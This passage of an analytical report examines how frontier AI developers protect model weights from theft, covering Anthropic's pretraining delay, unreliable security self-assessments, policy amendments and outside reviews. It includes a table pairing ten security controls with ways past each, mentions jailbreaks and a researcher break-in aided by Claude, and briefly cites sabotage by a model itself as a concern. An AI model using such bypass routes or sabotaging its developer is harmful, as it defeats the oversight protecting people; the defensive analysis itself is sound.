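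Neuberger's experience gives this judgement some weight, though it is hard to check without detailed security budgets. Some appointments show that the companies take spies seriously. OpenAI hired a veteran of nearly 24 years at the FBI to run its corporate security, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring its own staff. But these appointments cost little compared with isolating a training cluster.

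Companies' plans are better evidence than their hires, because preparing for SL5 takes years. Zachary Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, reviewed those plans in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) and concluded that developers were not seriously planning to protect the weights of the most important models, those that could greatly speed up AI research. He argues that if a state can steal such a model immediately, its developer can't slow down for safety without risking being overtaken.

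In 2025, only Anthropic said it aimed to protect future weights from states, and Stein-Perlman found this hard to believe without a more detailed plan. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had said nothing about future security. Companies have since revised their policies.

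Three of the four policies also had clauses for the kind of rivalry in the example. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. OpenAI reserved a similar right, provided it announced the change and stayed more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others did. Each clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single careless developer can lead them all to lower their standards.

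Stein-Perlman writes that even a safety-focused developer should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less safe competitors would rush ahead. If the careful developer falls behind, the most capable models will belong to companies that take less care, and a state can steal those models instead.

This reasoning is sound but limited, and it is also convenient, because every developer can think of itself as the careful one. It doesn't excuse a company from preparing. Stein-Perlman would like developers to reach SL5 as fast as they can. If that costs too much, he wants them to be clearly more secure than their competitors, get ready to prove it, say publicly that the race is making security worse, and try to arrange for everyone to improve together. The SL5 Task Force follows similar logic in aiming to make SL5 available without activating it.

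### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was a rare test of whether a leading developer will slow down for security without being forced to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives the main reasons as improving "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended.

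Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic's existing products stay on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

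Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's AI forecasting group. Its model suggests that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It notes that Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research.

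Lifland estimates how much time the world gains before AI becomes dangerous, while Amodei describes what the delay costs in a commercial race. At its revenue rate from the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $3.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent, the delay postpones about $750 million in sales.

Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly as the essay contained other news, but it does not support the idea that markets punish any company that slows down for safety.

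Commenters on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would invite a whistleblower. A third, RogerDearnaley, thought the delay was only one of several costly steps, but suggested it came at an easy moment, since OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn and Chinese developers were falling behind because distillation had become harder.

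The delay is also consistent with Anthropic's earlier conduct. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". Mowshowitz considers the company's record mixed, because it only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

The November decision is better evidence than the summer's pauses, which followed embarrassing incidents. It shows that a leader will accept a limited, one-off delay when it has plenty of money and its closest competitor has also slowed. SL5 would require much more. A developer working 10 percent more slowly would lose six weeks in fourteen months, and SL5's restrictions would last as long as the weights were worth stealing. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic named the security level it requires, missed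 it in January and kept waiting while a competitor moved ahead.

### Are the weights worth defending if others soon catch up?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to the expense. Amodei himself says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Rivals can use distillation to copy many of a model's abilities through its public service, and anyone can download open-weight models such as Kimi K3. If a state can get a model nearly as good within months, protecting the weights from state theft delays that state only by those months. The delay may be even shorter, because security that slows research also shortens the developer's lead.

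This is a serious argument about models already on sale. Suppose competitors need six months after a model's release to match it. A state that steals the weights on release day gets a head start of at most six months, which shrinks to three if it steals them three months later.

It is much weaker for models that are not sold to the public. Distillers train on a model's answers, and outsiders can't query a model that only the developer's staff can use. In the same example, a state that stole the weights as soon as training ended would gain nine months, including three in which no other outsider had access to anything comparable. A model that speeds up AI research could also help the thief build its successors, so a few months' lead might grow.

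Developers also keep versions of their models they never intend to release. attacksurfaceai lists several kinds, including "helpful-only" models without built-in refusals, models trained to misbehave so researchers can study them, and models given extra training on hazardous subjects such as biology to find out how dangerous they could become. The public version should refuse a distiller who asks for help with a weapon, but someone with the weights of a helpful-only version would get an answer without having to retrain the model.

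According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If an unreleased model helped make those discoveries, a state that stole its weights might be able to repeat them, however good the free alternatives were at ordinary work.

A developer that gets better at preventing distillation should expect more attempts to steal its weights, which is another reason to spend on security. RogerDearnaley points out that if Chinese companies can no longer copy American models by training on their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

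attacksurfaceai proposes a cheaper compromise than SL5 for everything. Developers would list every model they use internally, work out which ones pose more risk than their best public model, and give those enough protection to stop at least a leading state's standard operations (OC4). Few people need a model trained to misbehave, so strict controls on it would barely slow the company. The same controls would cost far more on the newest general-purpose model, which researchers and their AI agents may use all day to build the next one.

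## What developers' assessments of themselves are worth

A self-assessment is an organisation's own judgement of whether it meets a security standard. Most of what the public knows about how frontier developers protect their weights comes from the developers themselves, and their self-assessments can be wrong for four reasons.

A company may not know about gaps in its own security. For example, everyone may have forgotten a compressed copy of a model on a test server. The company may also have a motive to give itself a high score, because a low one can lose it a contract or delay a launch. If it writes the standard itself, it can change any requirement that becomes inconvenient. And if it keeps its evidence secret, nobody else can check the assessment.

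Different faults in self-assessments need different remedies. Penalties for false claims can deter a company from reporting a score it knows is too high, but they don't help when a company sincerely overrates itself. An outside inspection can catch both problems, unless the company has already lowered the standard to match its actual security.

### Scoring yourself out of 110

US defence contractors provide the best evidence on how accurate self-scores are, because they score themselves against one fixed list and inspectors have checked some of the results. Since November 2020, contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information have had to score themselves against NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 mostly ordinary precautions, and enter the score in a Department of Defense database. The same list is the basis for the second level of the department's certification scheme, CMMC.

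A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not fully met: 5 for each of the 44 most important, 3 for each of the next 14, and 1 for each of another 51. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, and a company without one cannot be scored. A company that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points and score −203.

This method leaves less room for generous scoring than most maturity models, because partial work usually earns no points. The department makes only two exceptions, for encryption and a second login check, where a contractor that has partly met the requirement loses 3 points instead of 5. Even so, the department assigns "low" confidence to any score a contractor gives itself. It reserves higher confidence for scores from its own assessors, who read the contractor's documents and, for the top rating, examine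 its systems.

### From 104 to −142

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, scored itself 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142, because it had deducted six points when it should have deducted 252. The company corrected the entry in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the US government. MORSECORP may have believed its first score, but ignorance can't explain why it left that score in place for eleven months after learning that it was wrong.

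Georgia Tech gave itself a cybersecurity score of 98. The Justice Department alleged that the score was for a campus-wide system that did not exist, and that the laboratory doing the defence research had lacked required antivirus software. The university settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability. In May 2025, Raytheon and a related company had paid $8.4 million over allegations that a system used on 29 contracts lacked a security plan, the only document without which the scoring method does not allow a score to be calculated.

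These cases show how wrong a self-score can be, but not how often self-scores are wrong. Many start with a whistleblower, who can receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers, so they come from companies where someone knew about the problem and was angry enough to report it. Audits are a little less selective. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined about ten contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The audit found basic failings such as weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unpatched software flaws. In 2023 the inspector general summarised five audits from the previous five years that had found similar weaknesses. The department's own assessors report that contractors most often fail the requirements for encryption and multifactor authentication, which are the two that earn partial credit.

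The inspector general did not pick contractors at random, so nobody can calculate from these audits what share of all self-scores is inflated. The department also has trouble meeting its own rules. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that parts of the department reported meeting 70 to 79 percent of selected requirements for their own systems that handle the same kind of information.

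Penalties for false reporting can make the score a contractor gives itself much more informative. In an invented example, half of all contractors meet the standard, and all of those report a high score. If 80 percent of the others also report a high score, a high score raises the chance that a contractor meets the standard from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If fear of prosecution cuts that 80 percent to 20, a high score raises the chance to 83 percent. But penalties deter only contractors that know their real score.

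### Certificates instead of promises

Officials announced CMMC in 2019 and at first planned to have outside assessors certify every contractor. In 2021, after complaints about cost, they decided to let companies with less sensitive information continue to assess themselves. The final contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025 and has four phases, which start a year apart.

In the first phase, contracts mainly require self-assessments, but a senior company official must affirm each result and reaffirm it every year. This makes it harder for a company to blame a false score on a junior employee. Under the rule, the second phase starts on 10 November 2026, when new contracts begin to require outside certification at level 2. The government's own assessments for level 3 follow in November 2027, and the rule applies in full from November 2028. The department expects to let only about 4,000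 of some 80,000 companies at level 2 assess themselves.

A company can still get a conditional certificate with 88 points out of 110 if it has met certain essential requirements and meets the rest within 180 days. Outside assessors also need checking. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department had not made sure that the assessment firms it authorised met all of its conditions. GAO had pointed out in 2021 that the department had no measures for judging whether CMMC achieved its purpose. The second phase is so new that nobody knows whether certificates will reflect companies' actual security better than self-scores did.

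### What carries over to AI developers

Like contractors, AI developers have a strong motive to score well, because a developer that finds its security inadequate may have to delay a model worth billions of dollars. It is less clear that they share the contractors' ignorance. Frontier developers employ some of the best security specialists in the world, whereas many defence contractors are small firms with none. But developers also have far more machines, suppliers and AI agents to keep track of, and these change much faster.

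The largest difference is who sets the standard. An inspector could tell MORSECORP that its score was −142 because the government had fixed both the list of requirements and the points for each, but no one can calculate an equivalent score for an AI developer that defines its own security levels. Developers also don't face comparable penalties outside their government contracts. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to very little or by wording its commitments vaguely.

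Investors may also sue, now that Anthropic has listed its shares, but an earlier case gives little guidance on how such a suit would go. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, whose software Russian intelligence had used to reach its customers. The commission alleged that the company's website described strong passwords and careful access control while employees were warning internally that both were poor. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed the claim about the website to proceed. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, before any court had decided whether the website's description was fraudulent.

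### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic has described its weight security in two risk reports, published in February and August 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It calls the stronger of its two sets of safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to its February *Risk Report* (2026), these safeguards should protect weights from most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

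The company lists three kinds of attacker that it does not aim to stop:

- state programmes that specifically target it, for instance with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days;
- "sophisticated" insiders, meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

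Anthropic wrote that defending against capable states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It therefore judges itself not ready to protect its weights from a determined state. This admission is more credible than a claim of readiness would be, because the company has little to gain by making it.

Readers could wrongly equate Anthropic's ASL-3 with RAND's SL3 because the names are similar. An SL3 system should probably stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, but ASL-3 doesn't require protection against the insiders who can get near the weights. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

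The August report, which covers events up to mid-July, keeps the same exclusions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic can judge its own defences but cannot inspect Google's or OpenAI's, so its claim about them is an informed guess, though it is consistent with Nevo's assessment of existing facilities.

Anthropic's models improved between the two reports, but the exclusions stayed the same. In February its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August it also had Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than any it had announced. The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). thezvi called it unacceptable to leave states out of scope now that the theft of such a model would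 be so damaging.

### Ten controls

Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it used more than 100 security controls when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The February report describes ten. The right-hand column below gives one way past each of the ten, inferred from how such controls work rather than claimed by Anthropic.

| Control | What it does | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
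| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of very large files | A compressed copy, sent slowly |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | Two compromised people, or an inattentive approver |
| Approved programs only | Stops other software from running on staff devices | A flaw in an approved program |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Control of a device that is already logged in |
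| Approved devices only | Keep other machines away from systems with weights | Control of an approved device |
| Storage restrictions | Block copies to outside cloud storage | A route that doesn't use cloud storage |
| Hourly login for powerful accounts | Makes stolen logins expire quickly | Waiting on the device until the user logs in again |
| Separate network zones | Keep an intruder in one zone out of the others | A flaw in the equipment between zones |
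| Central monitoring | Looks for unusual activity | Activity that resembles normal work |
| Approved network locations | Reject stolen logins used from elsewhere | Working from inside an approved location |

These measures are sensible, and together they would stop most thieves. But four of them (security keys, approved devices, hourly logins and approved locations) rely on the attacker not controlling an engineer's laptop while it is connected to the company's network. A state that used a zero-day to take over such a laptop could get past all four. It would still face the limits on outgoing data, the second approver and the monitoring.

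An outsider can't judge how much those remaining controls would help, because Anthropic hasn't published how fast data can leave, how many people can approve a request or how often they refuse one. The cap it describes could delay a thief for weeks or only for a single night.

The company also withholds the known weaknesses. It removed a passage about two-person approval and an entire appendix from its February report for reasons of public safety. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it removed caveats from six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Publishing the caveats would help thieves, but without them readers can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic can keep the details from attackers and still let an outside reviewer read them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of another part of the February report that included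 five passages missing from the public one.

### When the developer changed its own verdict

One judgement in the February report turned out to be wrong. Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", citing the filters that block dangerous requests. By then, a fault had switched off those filters for outside vendors' staff for about nine months without anyone noticing. In August, as thezvi notes, the company retroactively raised the February rating to "low". The Next Web considered this gap the most serious matter in the August report, although most coverage led with a different rating.

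The error concerned misuse, not theft, but it is evidence about the same process of self-assessment. Skilled staff wrote a long and careful report on safeguards they believed were working, but nobody had checked whether one group of users bypassed them. A similar mistake about weights would be harder to find, since a thief would not leave a record of conversations to search.

The February account of weight security also looks incomplete in hindsight. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), had already included ending "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". The two descriptions may refer to different kinds of access. If they overlap, Anthropic was still removing this access almost a year after declaring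 that it met ASL-3.

### A footnote in May 2025

Anthropic also wrote its own standard. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. For models that might help amateurs make weapons, those safeguards included the ASL-3 security standard, which covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

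On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude every "sophisticated" insider from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, whether or not a state was involved. The amended policy, version 2.2, defined sophistication by access alone, so a technician with no hacking skills counts as sophisticated if they can request an hour on a system that processes weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

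Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. First, the danger from amateur weapon-makers arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its refusals) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little to that risk. Second, for models that can automate junior research work, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

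Critics raised several objections within days. Criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't protected against employees with privileged access may not be well protected against criminals. A stolen model could also spread widely, whatever the thief's motive. ASL-3 has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold. By then the model could be speeding up AI research considerably, which would give a rival a strong reason to steal it.

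The timing worried them most, because if Anthropic already met the old wording, it had little reason to change it the week before it took effect. The company may have found late in the process that it fell short and changed the standard so that it would comply. There are also innocent explanations. Anthropic might have been able to meet the old standard only with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or staff preparing the launch might have noticed that the wording required more than anyone had intended. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true.

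Anthropic's argument about amateurs is reasonable, and it published the change openly, with an explanation and a marked-up copy of the text. But its description of the revision as "minor" is hard to accept, because the revision widened the exclusion from a rare kind of spy to everyone who could obtain the access a thief would need.

Anthropic's own employees decided whether it met the standard. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision after reading an internal report. They then shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. The standard called for independent testing and for audits of a sample of the controls, but Anthropic chose the auditors and kept their findings.

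### Amending a promise before breaking it

Anthropic also adjusted its rules to fit its conduct on another occasion. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases it responded partly by changing the policy, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

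A company should be able to correct a bad rule, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests. But a company that can always change a promise beforehand can avoid ever breaking one. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post first published on the Substack Obsolete, accused Anthropic of releasing a model it classed as risky without meeting requirements it had earlier promised to meet. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken any commitment, since it had changed the commitment first.

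In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It may also have dropped one of the few figures that outsiders could have tracked. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks, which would be between 265 and 530 people at its size in September 2026. The February report's account of weight security contains no such number.

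Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. The company itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which don't cover states that target it. For the industry, it also recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, along with controls strict enough to restrain even the chief executive. Anthropic says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

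That is more honest than a promise the company expects to amend, and it follows from the competitive pressures Anthropic cites. But it also leaves less to hold the company to. Anthropic now sets out its plans as goals in a public roadmap, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes the company's statement that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. The company grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had marked the goal of launching ambitious security research projects as complete and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Launching a project is easy to verify but doesn't make the weights any safer until the project succeeds.

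### Who counts as an insider?

A developer can also leave a key word undefined. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka wrote that he thought such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract the weights if a senior executive backed it.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, replied that the May amendment put this scenario out of scope. He counted cloud provider staff with authorised access as insiders too, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He also doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff or contractors. He guessed that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000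 people from the standard, while readers had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. Habryka said that what mattered was who could physically or digitally reach the machines.

Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6 percent, and did not think Anthropic was reckless to accept the risk. Anthropic's compliance with ASL-3 depends on the disputed question of whether cloud staff count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic can comply without protecting the weights from them. If they don't, it has to show that it could stop the data centre's owner, which current hardware makes very difficult. A state that recruited a cloud engineer would benefit from the same lack of protection.

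Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Three months later, the February risk report repeated the definition based on access to systems that process weights and left unclear whether a cloud provider's employees count.

### What the other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks that mention weight security, and all four reveal less about their defences than Anthropic does.

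Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's security levels, so it is the easiest to compare with an outside standard, and an assessor would at least know what to test. The company recommends SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. But SL2 is meant to stop lone professionals with $10,000, which is a very modest level for a model that could help with mass-casualty weapons. The framework also contains no evidence of which level Google has reached.

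OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a "High" standard of security before the company deploys a model with dangerous abilities. For a still more dangerous "Critical" category, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The High standard lists practices such as restricting access, monitoring systems and bringing in independent auditors, but OpenAI does not tie it to a RAND level or to an attacker with a given budget. A company could therefore pass a thorough audit against the list without anyone having asked whether its security would stop a team of 100 state hackers.

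In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta committed to preventing the theft of its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". No inspector could find that Meta had broken this commitment, because only Meta can decide what is practicable for its business.

xAI made the boldest claim with the least support. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 the company stated that its security was already sufficient to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor". Read literally, this covers even the well-resourced private groups that Anthropic admits it can't stop. A table that ranked developers by what they claim would therefore place xAI above Anthropic, although xAI published no list of controls, exclusions or test results to back up its claim.

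### Why ask the developers at all?

Despite these problems, self-assessments provide evidence that outsiders don't have. An outside tester may spend a few weeks at a company and see only the systems its staff think to show. The engineers who work there know which rule everyone ignores, which old server nobody dares to switch off and which manager approves every request. They can also update their judgement the day a new data centre opens, while an outside report may date from when the company was half the size.

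Candid developers also disclose things that no inspector would have known to look for. thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because the August one contained so much alarming material that the company did not have to reveal. Before ASL-3 had been tested in practice, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". The May 2025 amendment is public only because the company keeps a record of its changes. As with incident counts, penalising developers for their admissions would reward those that, like xAI, admit less.

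Self-assessments are therefore most useful when a company reports bad news. A developer that is ready for a state attack has no reason to deny it, so an assessor can largely accept a developer's statement that it isn't ready. Claims of success need more support, because even an honest company can miss problems. After Anthropic's July review of its test runs, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked what period and models the review had covered and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. These questions were about the review's coverage rather than the company's honesty, and the review had missed a fourth incident.

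Developers could make their claims easier to trust without revealing anything useful to a thief. Before each test by an outside team, the head of security could write down how likely the team is to reach the weights, and by which route, then publish the forecast with the result. If the head of security gives each of ten teams a 5 percent chance and four succeed, the forecasts were badly overconfident, even if the company holds security certificates. Developers could also ask their engineers, anonymously, how they would steal the weights and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic already goes further in principle. It argues in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, because companies may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Since April 2026, its trustees have been able to request an outside review of its risk reports,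 but according to thezvi, they did not request one for the August report.

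## What outside assessors can establish

What an outside review can establish depends on the assessor's independence and access. An assessor is independent if they can report bad news without losing pay, future work or permission to publish. Access is what the assessor may see and do, from reading published policies to running test attacks on the machines that hold the weights.

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines a third-party evaluation as one by an organisation distinct from the model's developer, and includes evaluations of security posture. This definition is loose, because it covers auditors whom the developer picks, pays and can replace. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), applies a stricter test by asking companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and its commercial dependence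 on them.

| Kind of review | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None | Everything the staff know about |
| Audit the developer pays for | Partial | Documents, interviews and samples of records |
| Rating based on published documents | High | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | High, within the developer's rules | Mostly systems reachable from the internet |
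| Simulated attack under a regulator | Fairly high | Live systems |
| Government inspection | High | Whatever the law allows |

In a voluntary review, the developer controls access and can refuse it to an assessor it expects to be harsh, so the most independent reviews of AI developers have mostly had the least access.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's account of the article. Reuters could not verify the report.

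Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND, which wrote the scale, had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Public accounts don't explain what evidence RAND used instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) describes the reviews as examining the companies' advanced systems, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement unless RAND examined them from outside.

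Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who now leads a research project on AI security at Oxford, gave the clearest judgement of any named person. She told the Financial Times that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China. It is unclear whether she relied on the same reviews. According to Mehta, Rosen also wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help.

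Anthropic's objection is a good reason to doubt the precise rating. Someone without access can't check how often staff refuse a request for the weights, or whether an old copy is still on a test server. Anthropic has said it used more than 100 controls for its ASL-3 standard but described only ten in its February report, so a reviewer working from that report would have missed most of them. The unpublished controls might raise the rating, and a forgotten copy would lower it.

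The objection has much less bearing on whether Anthropic could stop a state, because Anthropic says in its own reports that state attacks targeting it are out of scope. ASL-3 also requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, so a careful reader could arrive at the "just below SL3" rating from Anthropic's published policy alone. OpenAI's rating is harder to check because OpenAI publishes less about its defences.

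### Do the earlier estimates agree?

Other outsiders had already reached similar figures. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, put most labs at SL2 to SL3 and said reaching SL5 might take five years of research.

In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she deals with the companies' security staff, but she said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated these levels publicly. In 2026 attacksurfaceai judged the companies' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

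These estimates are consistent, but they support one another less than four independent measurements would. The assessors work in a small field, use the same scale and read many of the same documents, and none of the estimates comes with a published method that others could repeat. The estimates also can't show whether security has improved, because the difference between "just finishing SL2" in May 2025 and "just below SL3" in December 2026 could reflect a real advance or two people applying different thresholds to the same defences.

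### What a reader of public documents can learn

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index shows how much a careful reader can learn from public documents. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

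None of those grades measures weight security. The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot assess investment in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how those companies assess the cyber risks their models create. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered. Anthropic's first place in the index is therefore not evidence that its weights are safer than OpenAI's.

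Public documents are better at revealing what a company intends. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and readers can compare which attackers each plans to stop. The wording can greatly affect what a policy requires. A clause in Google DeepMind's framework, included in the Future of Life Institute's evidence, ties the company's commitments to the "security goals and principles" of RAND's levels, not to the specific measures RAND lists. Google could therefore meet its SL3 recommendation without, for example, restricting researchers to interfaces that resist copying, provided it judged that its own measures would stop the same attackers.

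Documents can also rule out a claim of readiness. If a developer plans to go no higher than SL3, it almost certainly hasn't built SL4 defences. But a reader can't tell from a plan for SL4 whether the developer has carried it out.

### Three people and a rival's model

Outsiders can learn more by attacking a developer's systems. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) says the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies pay outsiders who find and report flaws.

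A break-in like this is solid evidence because it doesn't depend on what the company says about itself. It was also carried out by three people, far fewer than the ten professionals RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. But breaking into one of a company's systems doesn't show that the intruders could have reached its weights, which may be behind several more layers of security.

Bug-hunting programmes are also much less useful when nobody reports a flaw. Their rules usually forbid deceiving employees, entering buildings or going further than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, all of which a state would do. If a month passes without reports, the company can't tell whether skilled people tried and failed or spent their time on a target that paid better.

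### How banks are attacked on purpose

Financial regulators have developed a kind of test that gives outside assessors much more access. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 for banks and other firms whose failure could disrupt the British financial system. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. A red team is a group that plays the attacker.

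Both schemes follow roughly the same steps:

1. The firm and the regulator agree which essential services to test, such as payments, and which systems support them. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test.
2. Intelligence specialists study who would really attack this firm, how those groups work and what an attacker could learn about the firm from outside. They turn this into a few realistic scenarios.
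3. A hired red team follows the scenarios against the firm's live systems, while the firm's defenders respond as they would to a real intruder.
4. The attackers and defenders go through what happened together. The firm then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator follows up.

The testers are not fully independent because the firm pays them, but they have to meet the scheme's standards, and regulators watch the test from the planning stage onwards. Under TIBER-EU, the authority can refuse to recognise a test that broke the rules. These checks make it hard for a bank to hire a lenient tester or leave its weakest system out of the test.

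Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that authorities select to undergo such tests. The tests normally take place at least every three years, and the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks.

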